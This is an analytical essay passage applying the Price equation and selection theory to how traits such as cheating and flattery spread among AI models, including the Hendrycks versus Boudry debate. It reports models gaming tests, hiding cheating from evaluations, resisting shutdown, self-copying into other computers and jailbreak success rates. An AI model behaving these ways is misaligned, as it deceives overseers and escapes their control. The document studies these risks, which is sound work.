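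A high ratio may show only that a company is growing fast, as Anthropic is. A company of 1,000 that hires 200 people and loses 100 has a ratio of 2, while a company of 100 that hires 110 and loses 10 has a ratio of 11. Both lose a tenth of their staff, but the first sends ten times as many people, and perhaps ten times as much knowledge, to its rivals.

Zeki's data also come from public information, which may miss some people. The data exclude managers and executives, who may know best how the parts of a training recipe fit together.

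In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Southern (2026) reported both moves in the same week in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Shazeer's move is more likely to spread methods of training language models. But two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper to Anthropic, and colleagues who move together can bring knowledge that none of them has alone. This analysis can't show what anyone taught a new employer.

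*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports earlier data from the investment firm SignalFire. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If these engineers took knowledge with them, Anthropic was learning more from OpenAI and DeepMind than they were from it.

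However, a company that hires an expert and then adopts the expert's method may have planned to adopt it anyway. Cloutier and colleagues treat OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown as an early sign that it was working towards reasoning models. If they are right, the hire was partly a result of the decision to use the method. A better test would compare companies that hired staff from the organization that invented a method with similar companies that didn't, to see whether the first group adopted it sooner.

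Companies try to slow these leaks. DeepMind reportedly holds back some sensitive papers for six months, and has used contracts that bar some departing researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay. Open models are about four months behind overall, so much of what such a researcher knows may be public or rediscovered before the new job begins, though their skill and judgement would stay useful for longer.

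### Hiring is not theft

A lawsuit between xAI and OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove that a secret moved with an employee. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to take confidential information. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let xAI amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), the judge found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

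The amended complaint failed too. Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer named Li to reveal secrets, or that anyone at OpenAI knew of a disclosure. The judge noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. OpenAI said Li had never worked there. *MTO Secures Dismissal of Trade Secret Claims Against OpenAI* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson, says the final dismissal on June 15 did not allow another attempt.

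In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Tishler, a litigator, explains that xAI must show that OpenAI received and used its secrets. Suspicious timing and even downloaded files are not enough. A study of how developers inherit training methods needs much the same evidence, because hiring someone from a rival shows only that a method could have passed from one developer to the other. But the ruling in the case doesn't show that nothing passed. Employees can legally take general skill and experience to a new job, and these may matter more for training a model than any document.

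### Which traits follow from the recipe

Developers that share a method also share some of its side effects, including unwanted ones. GRPO as DeepSeek published it averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token answer gets. The DAPO team found that this let long, rambling answers grow longer, and gave every token equal weight instead. Any developer that copied the published formula would have copied the tendency to ramble along with the gains in mathematics.

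Safety doesn't follow from reasoning training so simply. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and reported that this made the model harder to manipulate. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1-preview answered safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's tests of R1 gave the opposite result. Its researchers combined harmful questions with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards:

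| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's external filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

When DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning, it may have matched o1's safety too. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that o1 had a filter, as R1 did. If so, the fairer comparison is between o1 and R1 with its filter, and R1 then does slightly better on safety.

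The comparison with V3 is more informative because V3 and R1 have the same base model, so the difference of 49.5 points under jailbreaks must come from what DeepSeek did after training that base model. The difference can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the two models also learned from different example answers. Still, reasoning training accompanied a large gain in safety at one company and a large loss at the other. Whether the method leads to a safer model seems to depend on other parts of the developer's training process.

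The filter is part of DeepSeek's service, not the weights, so a derivative built from a downloaded copy of R1 inherits the 85.9%, not the 4.3%.

Some safety practices spread poorly even when they are public. OpenAI explained in its o1 announcement that it wanted to be able to read the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users. DeepSeek, by contrast, rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which people find easier to read, and its safety training judged the reasoning as well as the answer. A rival that copies whatever raises its scores has little reason to copy a precaution like OpenAI's, because benchmarks don't measure what is lost without it. The language reward slightly lowered R1's performance, so DeepSeek was willing to accept a loss when it could see the benefit.

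## Separating selection from deliberate redesign

If AI models cheat less next year than they do now, natural selection is only one possible reason. Users and developers might have abandoned the models that cheated most, so those models left no successors. Or every developer might have trained its next model to cheat less, which would lower the average even if all models had equally many successors. To distinguish selection from deliberate redesign, we need to know how many successors each model leaves and whether that number depends on how much the model cheats. Such a link between a trait and the number of successors is the last of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and there is much less evidence for it than for the other two, variation and heredity.

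### What counts as success

A model's fitness depends on what counts as a descendant. For released models there are at least four possible definitions, and under each one a model can have many descendants for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

| Measure of fitness | What it counts | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Users, running copies or text processed | Low price, a place in popular software, plenty of chips |
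| Derivatives | Models made from its weights | A permissive licence, a wide range of sizes |
| Use as a teacher | Models trained on its answers | Cheap or poorly guarded access |
| Survival of the recipe | Later models that keep its methods | The cost of changing a working system |

Usage is the least direct measure, because a model does not gain a successor by answering more questions. It matters because revenue from usage pays for the next version and developers tend to build on what people use.

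The model with the most new derivatives isn't always the most used. Qwen, for example, led open models in new derivatives but not in use on OpenRouter. Suppose a rival trains a model on Claude's answers, sells it for less and takes a third of Anthropic's customers. Claude would lose usage but gain a descendant, so its traits could become more common in the market even as Anthropic shrinks.

Old models often stay on sale beside new ones. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, a biology paper, handles overlapping generations by counting an individual that survives the period as one of its own offspring. By that rule, a model that stays on sale for another year has a fitness of at least 1, and one that its maker withdraws without a successor has a fitness of 0.

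### Whether a model's traits affect its success

People seem to reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. Those who received flattering answers rated them more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Longer answers also win more votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) adjusted the rankings for length and formatting in *Does Style Matter?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and GPT-4o mini fell.

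Random assignment and anonymous answers keep price and brand from influencing these comparisons. But several steps still separate a vote or a stated intention from a successor model, and nobody seems to have measured those steps.

Sales figures come closer to measuring fitness but are much harder to interpret. Suppose two cheap models flatter in 40% and 44% of conversations, and two expensive ones in 20% and 24%. Each cheap model has three successors and each expensive model has one. The four models average 32%, but weighted by number of successors, the average is 37%. The increase makes flattery look like an advantage, but customers may have cared only about price, since the two models at each price have the same number of successors. In that case, flattery would still spread if successors inherited it, but a developer could remove it without losing customers.

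Distribution can mislead in the same way. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and notes that Microsoft propped up Internet Explorer by requiring it for certain websites and preventing people from removing it. Anyone who compared browsers' features with their popularity in those years would have credited Internet Explorer's features with too much of its popularity. Computing power causes a similar problem, because a company with spare chips can serve more users and train more successors whatever its models are like.

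There are also too few frontier models to adjust for differences in price, distribution and computing power. Even before any such adjustment, a correlation between a trait and the number of successors across twelve models must exceed about 0.58 to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Developers have better data because they can give two versions of a model to random groups of users at the same price and compare how many users return. Outsiders could compare the number of derivatives among open models that share a maker, size, licence and release date.

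### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price worked out in the early 1970s how to split a change in a trait's average into two parts. Number the models in a population from 1 to n. Model i has trait value z and leaves W descendants. Dividing W by the average number of descendants gives the model's relative fitness w, which averages 1. Let Δz be the difference between the average of the model's descendants and the model itself. The average of the next generation is then

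$$\bar{z}' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(z_i + \Delta z_i)$$

because a model with twice the usual number of descendants contributes twice as much to the total. Subtracting the old average and separating the terms gives

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i z_i - \bar{z}}_{\text{Cov}(w,\,z)} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\Delta z_i}_{\text{change from parent to descendant}}$$

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with more of the trait leave more descendants and negative if they leave fewer. It is the selection differential S from the breeder's equation, which omits the second part.

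Suppose four models cheat in 2, 4, 6 and 8% of runs, and developers retrain every descendant to cheat one percentage point less often than its parent.

| Model | Cheating rate | Descendants | Relative fitness | Descendants' cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 | 2 | 1% |
| B | 4% | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| C | 6% | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| D | 8% | 1 | 0.5 | 7% |

- The parents average 5%. Counted once per descendant, they average (4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 6 + 8)/8 = 3.75%, so selection contributes −1.25 points.
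- Every descendant cheats one point less than its parent, so redesign contributes −1 point.
- The total is −2.25, which takes the average from 5% to 2.75%. The eight descendants confirm it: (4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 5 + 7)/8 = 2.75.

The equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It can't predict anything, and it doesn't show why some models left more descendants than others. If luck alone had assigned the descendant counts 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the four models, the arrangement in the table would have had a one in twelve chance of occurring. So a selection term of −1.25 in a population of four is weak evidence that anyone avoided the cheats.

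#### When redesign differs from model to model

The split is less clear if developers change some models more than others. Suppose they halve every model's cheating rate instead of lowering it by one point. The descendants of the four models then cheat in 1, 2, 3 and 4% of runs, and the average falls by 3.125 points to 1.875%. Selection still accounts for 1.25 points of that fall, or 40%.

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another version of the equation, which adds the covariance between parents' fitness and their descendants' trait to the unweighted average change from parent to descendant. In this version, selection contributes −0.625 and redesign −2.5, so selection accounts for only 20% of the change. Both versions are correct, but the usual one measures how strongly selection favoured some parents, while the alternative measures how much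 of that effect survived into the next generation. The two selection terms differ by a factor of two here because halving every rate also halves the differences between lines (a transmission ratio of 0.5). Anyone who attributes a percentage of a change to selection should therefore state which version they used.

#### What belongs in the second term

*Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation defines selection as change in how common things are and assigns all other change to transmission. For AI models, transmission includes deliberate retraining, side effects that no developer wanted, traits from an outside teacher and copying errors. The worked example calls the whole transmission term "redesign", which is justified only if developers are known to have intended the change.

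These unintended changes can be large, such as the 49.5-point difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in unsafe answers to jailbreaks. Even if only the top fifth of models had successors, selection could move the average that far in one generation only if the standard deviation among models were about 35 points. DeepSeek presumably did not want this change, so neither selection nor foresight explains it.

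Whether a change counts as selection or redesign also depends on the choice of population. Suppose a company makes five candidates from a model that cheats in 6% of runs. The candidates cheat in 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9% of runs, and the company releases the one that cheats least. This is a redesign that lowered cheating by three points if the population is released models, but it is entirely selection if the population is the candidates, since their average was still 6%. Much of what developers call training and testing involves choices like this, so two people can correctly describe the same event as design and as selection.

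A model built from scratch has no parent in the population, so the standard equation must be extended with a separate term to account for it. If a ninth model that cheats in 20% of runs joined the eight descendants in the worked example, the average would rise from 2.75% to 4.67%.

Researchers have already applied the equation to things that people make. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses it to separate selection from the non-random changes that contributors make to one another's work. Nettle concludes that cultural traditions may owe their apparent good design more to people's systematic changes than to selection among traditions. Similarly, a chatbot's helpfulness could easily owe more to its developers' deliberate changes than to selection among models.

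### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, first argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AIs will vary because an army, a company and a private user will each want an agent adapted to their own needs. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, will occur because developers make new AIs by copying, modifying or imitating earlier ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse an architecture or a dataset. Some AIs will also spread more than others, which is what Hendrycks means by fitness.

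The retention condition is easy to meet because any influence of one generation on the next counts. A transmission ratio of 0.01 would satisfy it, as would one of 0.9. Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how intense selection will be, and expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely and compete hard.

Hendrycks's appendix also gives a stricter set of conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, which require descendants to retain variation "without developmental bias", meaning that offspring do not differ systematically from their parents. Deliberate retraining introduces this bias. The strict conditions are sufficient for evolution by natural selection but not necessary, so selection can still act when they are not met. In that case, however, we can't predict from selection alone which way the average trait in the population will move.

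The other half of the argument is that selection favours selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the individual's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the individual intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so a gene that made males kind to all cubs would not last long.

In the main example for AI, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would help. Other companies then adopt agents like it. By similar reasoning, an AI that is hard to switch off, because a business depends on it or its users have grown fond of it, will outlast one that is easy to replace. Altruism does evolve in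 nature, mostly among relatives or between partners who can return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs that no longer need them.

Hendrycks also notes that engineers could inspect the rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue. Deep-learning systems replaced such programs because they performed better, even though nobody fully understands how they work. This is a good example of a property disappearing although nobody wanted to lose it. But it is evidence about methods, and doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish than Deep Blue was.

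The definition of selfishness is too broad. Hendrycks includes AIs that take over a task and leave people without jobs, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes AIs that help people build AIs that are more intelligent but less interpretable. By this standard, a spreadsheet that replaced a bookkeeper would count as selfish. If "selfish" means little more than "good at spreading, at some cost to people", it is unsurprising that selection favours it. The claim that selection also favours lying or resisting shutdown needs separate evidence that those traits help AIs spread.

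### Boudry and Friederich's reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems vary, form lines of descent and succeed to different degrees. But they argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it occurs, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

Dogs are a counterexample to the claim that selection produces selfishness whenever Lewontin's conditions hold. They meet all of the conditions, but people have bred most dogs to be friendly and obedient, and a dog that bites someone may be put down or kept from breeding. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that criterion AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

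Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. They claim only that such a system would have the traits its breeders wanted, and even a hostile government would not want a weapon that turns against it.

Hendrycks rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection because people's choices are rarely free. A developer that must keep up with its rivals selects whatever keeps it competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became much safer because passengers, voters and regulators insisted on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's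 bankruptcy.

These cases show that competition can reward safety when people notice the harm and object to it. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a person whose chatbot agrees with everything may notice only that it is pleasant to talk to, so there is no similar pressure against flattery. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has far more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in more ways, and that engineers understand its workings less well. They reply that breeders understood just as little for most of history, yet their selection was not blind.

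They also consider an AI that hides its selfishness to pass its developers' tests. They argue that this risks being circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For natural selection to produce such an AI, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

### How much of the disagreement is about selection

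Both sides think that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for selection. Whether to call the process natural selection or breeding is a verbal matter, as Boudry and Friederich say of breeding in general. The two sides disagree about whether selection will produce selfish AIs. Showing that some models leave more successors than others doesn't show that selfishness was the reason, and selection may still be occurring when developers breed for obedience.

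Darwin described two kinds of selection by people, and both occur in the AI market. He separated methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and the breed changes without anyone planning it. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*, argue that Darwin's comparison of breeding with nature was a generalisation from evidence as well as a teaching device. A developer choosing among candidate models is selecting methodically, while millions of users who each pick the assistant they enjoy are selecting unconsciously, since none of them has decided that the average assistant should flatter more.

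### Where breeding goes wrong

Breeding can produce traits that breeders never chose. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that breeding made poisonous. One was the Lenape, which American breeders released in 1967 because it made excellent crisps. It turned out to contain high levels of a natural toxin and was withdrawn from the market in 1970.

The Price equation shows how this happens. Suppose customers choose only on trait x, and each extra unit of x adds b to a model's relative fitness. An unchosen trait z then changes through selection by

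$$\text{Cov}(w, z) = b\,\text{Cov}(x, z)$$

so it moves whenever it is correlated with the chosen one. In the example of the cheap and expensive models, let x be 1 for a cheap model and 0 for an expensive one. The cheap models have a relative fitness of 1.5 and the others 0.5, so b is 1. The covariance between cheapness and flattery is 5, so selection raises flattery by 5 points although nobody chose it.

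A developer can select against an unwanted trait that came along with desired ones only after noticing it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's own account, reports that the usual evaluations had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

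This episode supports both sides. Users' preferences pushed the model towards a trait its developer did not want, as Hendrycks would expect. But OpenAI reversed the change almost at once after people complained, which is how domestication is supposed to work. A subtler change that nobody complained about would probably have stayed.

Selecting models by test score can also make their faults harder to detect. Suppose two candidate models both cheat in 8% of runs. The developer's test would catch the first model's cheating in 6% of runs and miss it in 2%, and would catch the second's in 1% and miss it in 7%. The developer builds on the second because it has the better test score. Compared with the average of the two candidates, detectable cheating falls from 3.5% to 1% and hidden cheating rises from 4.5% to 7%, while the total stays at 8%. Neither model needs a motive to hide its cheating, so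 the charge of circularity does not apply here. For the problem to grow over many generations, however, new models would have to keep varying in how well the test detects their cheating, and the developer would have to keep using much the same test.

Redesign can also be too small to offset selection. If users prefer the models that cheat more because they appear to finish more tasks, the four models that cheat in 2, 4, 6 and 8% of runs might instead leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 descendants. Selection alone would then raise the average cheating rate by 1.25 points, from 5% to 6.25%. If developers again retrained every descendant to cheat one point less, the average would still rise to 5.25%. Each company could truthfully report that its new models cheat less than the ones they replaced, even as cheating became more common across the market. If the retraining worked only half as well as the developers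 believed, the average would reach 5.75%.

But if the developers had halved every model's cheating rate, the average would have fallen to 3.125% even though users preferred models that cheat. Redesign should usually outweigh selection for faults that developers can measure and badly want to remove, such as open refusal to follow instructions. Selection and drift can have more effect on traits that few people test, and on traits such as flattery, where a thorough fix might drive away a developer's customers.

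### The 2026 debate on evolvable AI

The dispute widened in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their central distinction, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, is between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. They warn that current trends may soon produce AI that can evolve in the second way.

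Boudry replied in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length on a personal blog. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that a real ecosystem looks like Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra has produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which programming agents write modified versions of themselves, as a step in this direction. Boudry objects that this system is a breeding programme, because its agents reproduce according to their scores on two programming tests that people chose.

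Müller and colleagues also raised specific objections to the comparison with dogs, which Boudry quotes and answers.

They argue that breeders mostly change traits that don't affect control, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board and, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world.

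Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the reproduction of open-weight models, because hobbyists, customers and competitors all choose what to copy. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a common plan, and that many selectors with different tastes should push AIs in different directions. The second argument holds where tastes differ, but not for traits that nearly everyone likes, and the experiments on flattery suggest that a tendency to agree with the user may be one of these.

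They add that a platform might select for engagement even if the developer had selected for obedience. Boudry accepts that this could do harm but compares it to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive because addiction was profitable. In his view, calling the product selfish would only hide the people responsible. The two sides expect much the same outcome here, but because a government can regulate a company and not a gene, the choice of words affects the remedy.

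Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes sending PNAS a condensed version of these arguments. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. The arithmetic supports them. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses on average still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Over a billion uses, it would fail about a million times. However, this limit on testing applies to any complicated product, so it is a reason for caution about AI in general rather than evidence of natural selection.

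Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to make the copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. But copying alone would not meet Lewontin's conditions, and the copies would also have to keep reproducing for many generations.

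If that did happen, both sides think it would be hard to stop. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect controls to antibiotics, which favour the bacteria that resist them. Boudry agrees about the selection pressure but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs would help the defenders.

In its announcement of the PNAS paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. That would make change faster, but most of it would then belong in the second (transmission) term of the Price equation. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that intelligent systems in charge of their own development would have little reason to leave it to blind selection.

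Self-preserving behaviour may also come from imitation, rather than from selection or design. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, argues that AIs that appear to protect themselves are more plausibly imitating what people do in the texts they learned from. Boudry holds much the same view. But selection can still act on this behaviour if it is heritable, whatever its origin.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when breeding is turning into a less controlled process. They would check five things about an AI system: whether it can create new instances on its own, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions, whether something makes those versions vary, whether rewards, popularity or the ability to evade controls determine which versions continue, and whether the system can reach outside resources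 such as cloud computers.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which versions came from which. These records would identify each parent and its number of descendants, which the Price equation needs. Testing every parent and descendant in the same way would supply the trait values, and a note of what each developer meant to change would help separate deliberate redesign from accidental changes.

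## Whether fast imitation uses up the variation that selection needs

When developers copy one another's successes, their models become more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin's theory in *The Origin of Species*, his 1867 review of Darwin's book. He argued that crossing with ordinary animals would dilute any rare improvement until it no longer mattered.

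Jenkin imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed. One animal is born with an oddity that doubles its chance of surviving, but that chance is still only one in fifty. If it survives, it has to mate with an ordinary animal, so its young have about half its advantage. Their young have a quarter, and the next generation an eighth.

The arithmetic has a flaw. Jenkin gave the lucky animal 100 young, but in a species of constant size each pair must have 200 to replace itself. With the right number, the advantage is spread thinly over many descendants instead of being lost, so the species can still improve a little. The more serious problem with blending, which later biologists worked out, is that it destroys variation. Suppose two parents differ from the average by x and y, and their offspring differ by (x + y)/2. If parents pair at random and V is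 the variance among them, the variance among the offspring is

$$\frac{V + V}{4} = \frac{V}{2}$$

After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variation would be left. A species could stay varied only if half of its variation were new in every generation.

Genetics solved this problem, because genes do not blend. In some plants, a red flower crossed with a white one has pink offspring, but when two pink plants are crossed, a quarter of their offspring are red and a quarter white. The genes for red and white passed through the pink generation unchanged. Without selection or new mutations, only chance then reduces the variation, and in a population of N it takes about 1.4N generations to halve it. For a million animals, that is 1.4 million generations. (For a dozen it would be about 17.)

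Jenkin had considered this possibility and accepted that an improvement passed on undiluted would soon spread through the whole species. But such inheritance seemed to him contrary to experience, because an animal that inherited every trait in full from both parents would have to be both big like its father and little like its mother.

### Which channels blend

AI models inherit traits in several ways, and only some of them resemble blending.

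| Channel | Closest case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open model | Copying from one parent | There is no second parent to average with |
| Merging models by averaging | Blending | The new weights lie between the parents' weights |
| Adopting a published method or hiring people who know it | Genes | A developer usually either uses a method or doesn't |
| Distilling from several teachers | Blending, for general tendencies | The student learns from a mixture of their answers |

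Methods are an imperfect match for genes, because many have settings that a developer can place anywhere between two rivals' choices. Merging is also an imperfect example of blending, because a model with averaged weights may not behave like an average of the models that were merged.

Distillation can also turn differences between models into variation within each model. Suppose one teacher always names the oak when asked for a tree, and another always names the maple. A student trained equally on both will name each about half the time. If every new model learns from the same mixture, all the models will be alike, and selection among them can't use the variation within each one.

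### A model of imitation and novelty

Most imitation is partial. Suppose that in each round of releases, every developer closes a fraction c of the gap between its model and a common target, such as the market leader. It also makes changes of its own, which are independent of its rivals' changes and have variance σ². If V is the variance between models before the round, the variance afterwards is

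$$V' = (1 - c)^2 V + \sigma^2$$

The factor is squared because variance is an average of squared distances. If every model moves halfway to the target, the distances between models halve and the variance falls to a quarter. The target's position does not affect the variance, because moving a shared target shifts all the models by the same amount.

The variance stops changing when the amount lost to imitation equals the amount gained from novelty. Setting V' equal to V gives

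$$V^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - (1 - c)^2}$$

The table shows the result when σ² is 1. The last two columns assume that only the top fifth of models have successors, and that developers imitate the market average from before this selection. The parents' advantage is S from the breeder's equation, and the gain is how far the next generation's average rises.

| Share of gap closed (c) | Variance between models | Share of variance that is new | Parents' advantage | Gain |
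|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 19% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 75% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 99% | 1.4 | 0.1 |

However fast developers copy, the variance can't fall below 1, the amount of fresh novelty, so Jenkin's problem doesn't make selection impossible. But the gain from selection falls by a factor of about twenty between the first row and the last, while the parents' advantage only roughly halves. Most of the drop comes from weaker heredity, because successors keep only a fraction 1 − c of whatever set their parents apart. When c is 0.9, a model that beats the market passes on a tenth of its lead.

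The variance also falls quickly. If c rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the variance would drop from 5.26 to 2.32 after one round, 1.58 after two and 1.39 after three. With major releases about six months apart, most of the loss would happen within a year.

#### When novelty falls too

The floor exists only if developers keep making as many independent changes as before. A company that can easily copy its rivals may run fewer experiments of its own. If the variance of novelty falls in proportion to copying, from 1 to 1 − c, the three values in the table become 4.74, 0.67 and 0.10, and there is no longer a floor. Copying errors add variation, because a developer that fails to reproduce a rival's recipe often ends up with a new one.

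Developers' changes may also not be independent. If they all buy the same new dataset, their models change together without adding to the differences between them. If 80% of the variance of novelty were shared, every figure in the variance column would fall to a fifth of its value.

One-word answers suggest that much of the novelty in models' output is shared. Parikh found that models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. Their answers included 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when they were asked simply for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian.

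### Copying success is a form of selection

Imitating the average of the whole market cancels some of what selection achieved. If developers instead imitate the average of the successful fifth, the next generation gains the parents' full advantage (3.2, 1.6 or 1.4) at any speed of copying, though imitation still reduces variation.

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, went further and treated imitation as part of the evolutionary process. Businesses can rarely calculate which course will make the most profit, but successful practices still spread because firms that happen to use them prosper and others copy them. Alchian compared this to a plant that grows towards the sunny side of a building simply because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. In his account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit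 to natural selection.

A simple rule for copying shows how close the comparison is. Suppose a share x of developers use method A and the rest use method B, which pays less. In each round, every developer compares itself with one other, chosen at random. If the other is doing better, it switches to the other's method with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff π. The expected change in A's share is

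$$\Delta x = s\,x(1 - x)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

where s says how readily developers switch. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, and use it to describe how a fitter type spreads when it has more offspring. Here A spreads although no company has grown, shrunk or founded another.

The term x(1 − x) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait, so this kind of selection also depends on variation and uses it up. If s times the difference in payoff is 0.5, A's share rises in one round by 4.5 percentage points when 10% of developers use it, 12.5 points when half do, and 2.4 points when 95% do.

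Whether to call this selection depends on what counts as an individual. Suppose 3 of 12 developers use a method, and a year later 9 do. If the individuals are companies, each has one successor, which is itself a year later. Selection then contributes nothing, and the whole rise of 50 percentage points falls in the second term of the Price equation, the change between parent and descendant. If the individuals are instead uses of a method, the 3 uses of the successful method have left 9 descendants and the 9 uses of its rivals have left 3, so selection accounts for all 50 points.

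Fast imitation therefore weakens selection among developers but can strengthen selection among methods. This can help useful methods spread, along with their side effects.

### Copying whatever is common

Developers sometimes follow general practice without checking what pays. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied conformity, by which they meant that people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. If 60% of a group does something, a newcomer who copies one random member has a 60% chance of doing it too, and a conformist has a higher chance. A simple version of their model is

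$$\Delta x = D\,x(1 - x)(2x - 1)$$

where D is the strength of conformity. With D at 0.5, a practice rises from 60% to 62.4% in one round, and in another group it falls from 40% to 37.6%. Each group becomes more uniform while the difference between the groups grows. Conformity can thus destroy the variation that selection among individuals needs and preserve the variation that selection among groups needs.

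It can also keep out a better method. Suppose a method's higher payoff is worth 0.1 in the replicator equation, and developers also conform with D at 0.5. The method spreads only if

$$0.1 + 0.5(2x - 1) > 0$$

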